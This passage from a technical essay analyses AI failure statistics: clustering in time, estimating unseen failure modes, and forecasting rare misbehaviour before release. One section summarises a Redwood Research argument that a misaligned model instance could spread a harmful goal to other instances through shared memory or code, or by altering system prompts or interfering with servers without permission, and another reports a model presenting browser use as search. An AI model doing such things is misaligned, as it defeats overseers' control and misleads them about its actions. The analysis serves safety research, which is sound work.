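The failure rate can also rise because people start asking harder questions. In the earlier example with scanned forms, a tax deadline that temporarily raised the share of requests from users with scanned forms from 10% to 40% would raise the overall failure rate from 5% to 17%. Sending a fixed set of test prompts every hour helps identify the cause. A system fault should affect the results on these prompts too, while a change in what users ask should not.

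For almost three months in 2025, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026, *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*) asked one fixed version of GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics question ten times every three hours. The 6,930 answers had an average score of 0.632 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no drift over the period. They report daily and weekly rhythms that accounted for 20% of the variance and moved the score by up to 0.139 from peak to trough. They suggest that providers may use methods that need less computation when their servers are busy, but acknowledge that they have not shown this.

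The evidence for a rhythm is weak, because random variation between answers accounts for nearly all the variance in the averages. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent answers would have a variance of 0.260² / 10, or 0.0068. The actual averages had a variance of about 0.0069, calculated from the reported strengths of the rhythms and their 20% share. The difference corresponds to real changes in the score with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The real variation could easily be zero, but up to three points would also be consistent with the data.

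The significance test has a related problem, because Tschisgale and Wulff checked 87 frequencies separately against a threshold that random data would exceed 5% of the time. About four frequencies would pass by chance even in a series with no rhythm, and they found six peaks. None was at exactly 24 hours, which they attribute to a daily rhythm that changes over the week.

*Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on a data-analysis task over five days, including a weekend. Responses were faster at the weekend, but scores were fairly stable. Anthropic said in its 2025 postmortem that it never reduces model quality because of demand or time of day. However, products that count a slow answer as a failure could have a daily cycle of failures even if answer quality never changed.

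### Shared memory and messages between agents

An agent can also pass an error to other agents. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks and confirmed 170 silent failures, which standard checks do not detect. It also traced how a security omission at one stage of a pipeline carried into later stages. This clustering occurs within a single task, but if agents on different tasks read the same memory or edit the same code, an error can also spread between tasks, and failures will then cluster in calendar time.

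*Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, applies this idea to AI systems that pursue harmful goals. Redwood argues that a model with mostly benign motivations might still adopt a harmful goal in rare situations, perhaps when given an unusually ambitious task. Tests before release could easily miss those situations. An instance (one running copy of the model) with an ambitious long-term goal would have a reason to spread it, because more instances would then be working towards it.

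The argument also requires some way for one instance to affect others. Redwood suggests shared code, text on the internet and stored memories. An instance running without permission inside the company might also alter system prompts or interfere with the servers. Some of these routes don't require a plan, since a model may continue a pattern of behaviour it finds in its input.

In statistical terms, this hypothesis is self-excitation between conversations. Let R be the average number of other instances that each affected instance directly affects. If R is below 1, outbreaks die out and have an average size of 1 / (1 − R), which is 10 instances when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, an outbreak can keep growing until somebody stops it. Testing each conversation in isolation can estimate how often outbreaks begin, but it cannot estimate R because it removes every channel through which one instance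 could affect another. A test of the hypothesis would compare groups of agents that share a memory with groups that do not.

Redwood's main example is the period when Grok, xAI's chatbot, often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. This is evidence that a strange trait can become common in deployment, but a faulty prompt released by a developer would also make many replies go wrong together. Evidence that the trait spreads would be stronger if replies were more likely to have it when their input contained earlier examples of it. Redwood also mentions a researcher's reports of less extreme cases with Claude.

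Redwood considered harmful spread "quite unlikely right now" for models such as Claude Mythos Preview, because they were too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning. It expects these limitations to lessen as capabilities improve. Of the five companies' safety documents Redwood compares, only Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos addresses this kind of spread.

One reply is that earlier deployments showed no spread of goals, so a slightly more capable model in a similar setting probably won't either. Redwood finds this somewhat reasonable but objects that capabilities change between deployments. It also argues that a model might try to spread a goal only when it was likely to succeed, so a lack of earlier attempts would be less reassuring.

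### When to expect clustering in calendar time

Failures cluster in calendar time only if something that causes them changes while the log is running. If the routing bug had always affected 0.8% of requests, with the load balancer choosing a server at random each time, failures would have been more frequent but no more clustered than without the bug. Sticky routing would have grouped them within conversations, but with many users the hourly totals would still have varied only slightly more than those of independent requests. A model with fixed weights on a laboratory's own machines should show little calendar clustering if the test prompts arrive in random order. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend comparing such a model with one on a provider's servers.

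The amount of traffic matters as much as the size of the change. Suppose that a service receives m requests an hour and has a long-run failure rate of f, and that its true hourly rate varies around f with a standard deviation of s. The variance-to-mean ratio of the hourly failure counts is then about

1 + m × s² / f

With f at 1% and s at 0.2 percentage points, the ratio is 1.04 for 100 requests an hour and 41 for 100,000. A customer sending 100 requests an hour could treat hourly failures as independent with almost no effect on its error bars. A provider handling 100,000 an hour, with the same hourly variation, would get error bars more than six times too narrow by making that assumption.

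Gradual releases reduce the size of a burst because fewer users receive a faulty version before somebody notices. They also make its start less abrupt, so a chart of the overall failure rate may show a slow drift instead of a jump. Comparing users on the old and new versions during the same hour avoids this problem and controls for changes in what people ask.

A short log may contain no bad period even if the system has them regularly. If bad periods start independently about three times a year, there is a 78% chance that no new one starts in a given month, and failures in that month could look entirely independent.

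## Predicting a large deployment's failure modes from a small sample

The waits described so far concern one failure mode at a time. A team preparing a large deployment faces many modes, most of them rare, and has usually seen far less traffic than the deployment will handle. It needs to know how many modes it has missed, which modes are likely to cause the next failures, and how often a rare mode will occur at full scale. A trial in this section is one request unless stated otherwise.

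Suppose mode i occurs on a share pᵢ of requests. If requests are independent, a sample of n requests misses that mode with probability (1 − pᵢ)^n. Adding up the chances of not missing each mode gives the expected number of distinct modes in the sample:

expected modes seen = Σ (1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n)

The formula still holds if some modes often occur together, because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values even when the quantities are correlated. It requires only that each mode occur independently from one request to the next.

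Suppose an assistant has 30 failure modes. Three common modes each affect 1 request in 100, seven mid-frequency modes each affect 1 in 1,000, and twenty rare modes each affect 1 in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 independent requests contains 39 failures on average. It will almost certainly include all three common modes, and on average it will include 4.4 of the mid-frequency modes and 1.9 of the rare ones, for a total of 9.3. The team would see less than a third of the modes, but those modes would account for about 89% of future failures.

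### What clustering does to the count

Now suppose each mode follows its own two-state model with the same long-run rate as before. Its bad spells last 20 requests on average, and half the requests in a bad spell fail in that mode.

| Requests read | Modes seen, independent trials | Modes seen, consecutive requests with bursts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 22.6 | 9.1 |
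| 100,000 | 30.0 | 22.3 |

A run of 1,000 consecutive requests still contains 39 failures on average, but they come from 2.7 modes instead of 9.3 because the same few modes repeat. The team has to read roughly ten times as many consecutive requests to see as many modes, which matches the average burst of 10.5 failures. If it draws the requests at random from a very long log, it gets the figures in the middle column even though the failures cluster.

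Several modes can also share a cause, as when a faulty server both cuts answers short and corrupts their formatting. The expected number of modes in a sample is the same as if those modes had separate bursts, but the actual number varies more from sample to sample. Most samples miss the whole group, and a few contain all of it.

Clustering also makes unseen failure modes look less important than they are. Biologists met the same problem when counting species, and *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains how Fisher and two colleagues used the species seen only a few times to learn about those not seen. The simplest version is the Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of types seen exactly once by the sample size to estimate the chance that the next draw is of a new type.

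In 1,000 independent requests to the invented assistant, about 4.4 failure modes appear exactly once on average. Dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of 0.44% for the chance that the next request fails in a way the team has not seen, which matches the true chance. With bursts, the true chance after 1,000 consecutive requests is 1.9%, half the overall failure rate. But a bursty mode that appears at all usually appears many times, so only about 0.2 modes appear exactly once on average. The estimate is then about 0.02%, roughly a hundred times too low.

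Counting bursts instead of failures corrects the estimate. The 1,000 requests contain about 3.7 bursts, and about 1.9 failure modes appear in exactly one burst. Dividing 1.9 by 3.7 gives an estimate that about half of future bursts will come from new modes, which is correct. This works here because every mode has the same average burst size.

### Covering the next failure with recent fixes

Clustering makes it harder to list all the failure modes but easier to guess which one will occur next. Suppose the team always has a remedy ready for only the most recent failure mode. If the assistant's failures are independent, that remedy fits the next failure about 20% of the time, slightly less than the 26% for a remedy for one of the common modes. If the failures are bursty, the remedy for the most recent mode fits about 90% of the time.

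A computer cache uses the same pattern when it discards the item that has gone unused for longest. However, most of the advantage can come from popularity alone, as it did in Feitelson's web server log. A team can measure how much a list of recent failure modes gains from clustering by comparing the list's coverage on the real log with its coverage after shuffling the mode labels.

The gain lasts only as long as the burst. Permanently repairing whichever mode failed last removes 20% of all future failures on average, whether or not failures cluster, because clustering doesn't change each mode's long-run share. The most recent failure is therefore more useful for choosing quick, temporary remedies, such as switching off a broken tool or adding a reminder to the prompt. These would probably come too late in a bad spell of 20 requests, but they could prevent most of the harm from a faulty release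 that lasts five days.

In *DeepEdu-F*, 81% of failures resembled a later one, about half (73 of 142) resembled at least five later ones, and 17 resembled at least twenty. This recurrence alone doesn't show that failures cluster in time, or that a recent failure predicts the next one better than an old failure does. A group of ten similar failures contains five with at least five later matches, whether the ten occur in one afternoon or are spread over the whole run.

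The agent in *DeepEdu-F* stores failures that an automatic checker has confirmed. When it diagnoses a new failure, it retrieves earlier ones by similarity of meaning, overlap with the stored diagnosis and past usefulness. It does not rank them by date, so it can make use of recurring failures even if they don't cluster in time.

The same paper gives a reason to keep such lists short. On a benchmark of financial questions, an agent that could only add lessons to its notes accumulated 919 entries over 1,000 training steps. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked at 57% after 150 steps and then fell to 7%. By the end, the software could not extract an answer from 72% of its outputs. This was one run with one method, but it suggests that including a complete record of past failures in a model's input can do more harm than good.

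### How fast new modes turn up

A discovery curve plots the number of distinct failure modes found against the number of failures examined. Arbuzov and colleagues postulate that, within one fixed deployment, the curve rises no faster than A + σ ln T until it reaches a ceiling, where T is the number of failures examined and A and σ are constants for that deployment. A curve rising at this maximum rate gains the same number of modes each time T doubles.

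They calibrate the curve on three published catalogues of model errors, each with between 8 and 20 categories. The most conservative value of σ, 1.85, comes from a catalogue of 17 categories based on roughly 10,000 failures. Each catalogue gives only the endpoint of a curve, and they note that nobody had yet plotted the full curve by drawing subsamples of increasing size.

A count of failure modes at a single sample size cannot determine how that count grows. Arbuzov and colleagues treat a power law, which word counts in large texts usually follow, as the main alternative to logarithmic growth. A logarithmic curve through 17 modes at 10,000 failures reaches 21 modes at 100,000. A curve that grows with the square root of the number of failures, a typical power law for words, passes through the same point but reaches 54. Finding five more modes after the first 17 would take about 15 times as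 many failures under the logarithmic curve, but only 1.7 times as many under the square-root curve.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures how many failure types appear in samples of different sizes. The researchers drew ten random subsamples of each size from 3,211 failed runs of multi-agent systems, which had been labelled with 26 detailed failure types.

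| Failed runs sampled | Share of the 26 labels found | Labels found |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% | 21.0 |
| 200 | 91.9% | 23.9 |
| 500 | 95.4% | 24.8 |
| 2,000 | 99.2% | 25.8 |

This curve flattens faster than a logarithm. Going from 50 runs to 200 added 2.9 labels, while going from 500 to 2,000, also a fourfold increase, added only 1.0. The curve has to flatten because the list of labels was fixed and the full set of runs contains all 26 by construction. An analyst who used the same method on a new log, without a list in advance, might keep finding new types. Random subsampling also removes any effect of order, so the curve describes a random sample, not the first 50 failures after a launch.

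Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had no closed list of failure modes in *PROBE*, a benchmark that tests how well coding agents find bugs in 20 software repositories. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna over all the repositories ten times. Here each run is a trial, and each distinct bug report counts as a failure mode. The first five runs produced 5,689 distinct reports, and the next five raised the total to 7,472.

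Three models were fitted to the number of findings that appeared in exactly one run, exactly two runs, and so on. The simplest assumes a finite pool of findings, each equally likely to appear in a run. Its best fit has a pool of 7,577 findings, of which five runs would have uncovered about 6,700, but the five runs actually uncovered 5,689. A finite pool with varying probabilities also fitted poorly. The third model, a stable-beta process, did fit. It has a core of findings that appear in most runs and an endless supply of very rare ones, so the total number found eventually grows as a power of the number of runs, with an exponent of 0.29.

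The fitted values imply about 1,100 new findings in going from one run to two, 1,400 from two to four, and 1,700 from four to eight. A logarithmic curve would add the same number with each doubling. This is good evidence against logarithmic discovery for individual bugs, but Arbuzov and colleagues are concerned with broad categories. Paina and colleagues sorted their findings into just 33 bug types, and the number of types would have levelled off while the number of individual bugs was still rising. A team therefore has to decide how finely to separate failure modes before estimating how many remain.

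False alarms can also make the number of findings keep growing. Paina and colleagues note that a fixed repository contains a finite number of bugs, so if findings grew without limit, most would eventually have to be false alarms. A panel of models confirmed 84% of the findings that did not match a bug the maintainers had fixed, so false alarms were a minority in single runs. Similarly, a careless grader reading a log of assistant failures could keep reporting new failure modes that are not real.

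The stable-beta fit assumes that runs are independent given the probability of each finding. That is reasonable when an agent starts each run from scratch in an isolated copy of the same code, but it would be a poor assumption for successive days of live traffic, where the probabilities change.

### Reading about 100 traces

*How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) recommends starting with 100 diverse traces to learn how a product fails. Husain and Shankar advise annotating at least 30 by hand, then having a coding agent search the rest for similar problems, and continuing past 100 until new traces stop revealing new failure modes.

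A random sample of 100 traces has at least a 95% chance of including a given failure mode that affects 3% or more of traces. The chance is 63% for a mode that affects 1% of traces and 10% for one that affects 0.1%. In the first 30 traces, only modes that affect about 10% of traces or more have a 95% chance of appearing. An agent that searches the later traces for problems like those already noted will mostly find more examples of known modes, so it will find fewer new ones than somebody reading the same traces without being told what to look for.

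Fifty traces were enough to find 81% of the detailed labels in the multi-agent study, but all 50 were failed runs. A product that fails in 5% of sessions would have only about five failures in 100 random traces. Reading only sessions that ended in a complaint or an error saves effort but misses failures that nobody noticed.

The advice to stop reading traces when nothing new appears is risky. If 5% of traces contain a failure mode the reader has not yet seen, there is a 36% chance that 20 random traces in a row will contain none of them, and the reader has many chances to hit such a run. *The Statistical Compass* makes the same point about species, whose discovery slows long before all of them have been found. When the traces are consecutive and come from a product with bursty failures, a run with no new modes may only mean that the product is between bursts.

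*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a more formal stopping rule. It computes an upper bound on the chance that the next session contains an unseen failure mode. The bound is designed to stay valid however often the tester checks it and whenever the tester stops. It also stayed valid in experiments where one session could contain several modes, which the standard Good–Turing estimate does not allow for. A team could keep reading sessions until the bound fell below a level chosen in advance.

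The most useful part of the 100-trace advice for handling bursts is diversity, because traces from many users, tasks and weeks rarely come from the same burst. However, a deliberately varied sample over-represents unusual tasks, so the team should not use it to estimate how common each failure mode is.

Once a failure mode is known, its clustering in time can make more examples easier to find. Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples per mode for testing a model that grades answers. If 1% of traces contain the mode, finding 100 examples by random sampling requires reading about 10,000 traces. Searching just after a known failure is much quicker if the mode comes in bursts, but the examples may then share one user or one incident, so a grader that handles them well may still fail on examples from other users or incidents.

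### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Some failures are too rare to appear in any sample of practical size but serious enough that one case matters. Anthropic's *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that a test may use thousands of queries while a deployed model handles billions a day. The paper replaces the yes-or-no result of each query with its elicitation probability, the chance that a fresh answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be measurable even for a query that has never produced a harmful answer.

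The highest elicitation probabilities in a test set grow predictably as the set gets larger. If p is the highest probability expected among n queries, then −ln p falls by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if the tenth-highest probability in a test of 1,000 queries is 1 in a million and the highest is 1 in 10,000, the values of −ln p are 13.8 and 9.2, a ratio of two-thirds. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then have a −ln p of about 6.1, or a probability of 0.2%. In 100,000 queries it would be 1.7%. Jones and colleagues transform the ten highest probabilities to make the relationship linear, fit a line to them, and extend it to the size of the deployment.

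Most of their tests used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of up to 1,000 queries on Claude models from 2024, they forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among as many as 90,000, and the chance of at least one harmful answer in as many as 500,000. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Forecasts for the riskiest query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they would make a deployment look safer than it is.

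The method accounts for one source of clustering, the large differences in failure rate between prompts, and extrapolates from those differences, which a single pooled rate would ignore. But it assumes that the test and deployment queries are independent draws from the same distribution. It also computes the chance of at least one failure as 1 minus the product of (1 − pᵢ) over all queries, which treats the answers as independent once the prompts are fixed. The experiments met these conditions by design, since a model generated the queries one at a time from the same instruction, so they don't test what happens when real users send requests in bursts.

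The first danger is repetition in the test set. If one user sent ten rewordings of the same risky request, those could have the ten highest probabilities, and the fitted line would depend on a single user. Keeping one query per user, or grouping near-duplicates before the fit, would avoid this.

If users send every prompt ten times after release, 100,000 requests contain only 10,000 distinct prompts. In the example above, the riskiest of them should have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, not 1.7%. A forecast that counted requests instead of distinct prompts would be too high for the worst prompt, although any user who found a risky prompt would try it ten times.

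A bad period can make the forecast far too low. Suppose the forecast expects 0.1 harmful answers over a whole deployment, which gives a 10% chance of at least one. If a faulty system prompt then raises every elicitation probability 100-fold for 5% of the traffic, the expected number rises to about 0.6 and the chance to 45%. Testing under the correct prompt would not reveal this, however many queries were run. Attackers who build on a partial success cause a similar problem, because their later queries no longer come from the original distribution. Jones and colleagues say they did not study such shifts. They suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment, which would let a developer update the forecast soon after a bad period began.

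### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI forecasts more common failures by sampling real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that users had with the previous model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and let the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing the results of a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast failure rate for the new model.

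OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a test of its forecasting method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The median error was a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. For GPT-5.4, the largest miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

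The simulation was best at detecting changes in misbehaviour rates between releases. When a rate changed by at least half, it correctly predicted the direction much more often than OpenAI's older test prompts did. But over all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, it did no better than assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a random sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average and none 37% of the time. For entirely new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues set a stricter limit. They assume their audit will detect a new kind if it occurs at least ten times in the sample, and they allow a 5% chance of missing at least one of up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 replies, their detection limit is about 1 in 35,000, a rate at which they would expect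 20 cases in the sample.

This calculation assumes independent sampling. The companion article, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), makes the same assumption when it notes that 100,000 samples give a 95% chance of at least one case if the true rate is 0.003%. Random sampling justifies the assumption even for bursty failures, but only for the period the sample comes from. For GPT-5.4, that period was the two weeks starting seven days after release.

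Suppose a new kind of misbehaviour appears only during bad periods, which last five days and start about three times a year. During these periods it affects 1 reply in 1,000, so its long-run rate is about 1 in 24,000, well above the detection limit. But a two-week window has about an 86% chance of overlapping none of the bad periods, so an audit of that window would probably find nothing. Spreading the same number of replies over several months would help, but adding more from the same two weeks would not.

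The simulation also depends on a stable mix of conversations. In the scanned-forms example, a tax deadline raised the failure rate from 5% to 17%. A developer who sampled conversations that week would forecast a rate more than three times too high for an ordinary week. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, rates varied more between weeks within one release than between successive releases, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. They suggest using the most recent traffic to keep the mix up to date. But the shorter and more recent the window, the more one unusual week can distort the forecast.

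Sheahan and Carroll tested a much older mix of traffic by replaying WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. According to Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent traffic, which is a modest loss of accuracy for ordinary chat. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely linked to agents, which are rare in WildChat's short conversations, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the other kinds.

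Self-excitation could also cause errors in the prediction. The new model writes only one reply, and the earlier replies in the conversation are its predecessor's, so a model that tends to repeat its own mistakes would have none to repeat. Williams and colleagues ran a similar check by having GPT-5.4 continue both GPT-5.2's conversations and its own. They estimate that, if the simulation had reproduced real serving conditions perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Self-excitation between turns was therefore probably not a large source of error for these categories, unless some other difference between the two sets of conversations hid it.

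Most of the largest errors came instead from differences between the simulation and the live product. A serving fault during the two weeks would look the same in this comparison, because it would affect the live replies but not the regenerated ones. Nothing suggests that this happened with GPT-5.4, but regenerating replies from several separate days would help distinguish the two, because a lasting difference should affect every day and a temporary fault only some.

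For coding agents, the simulation has to imitate tools as well. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with a coding agent and had another model simulate the tools. When this model could see the original run, it could also reproduce temporary outages and connection problems. They consider this important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. The forecast then includes the tools' bad periods from the sampled weeks, and it is too low if there are more of them after release.
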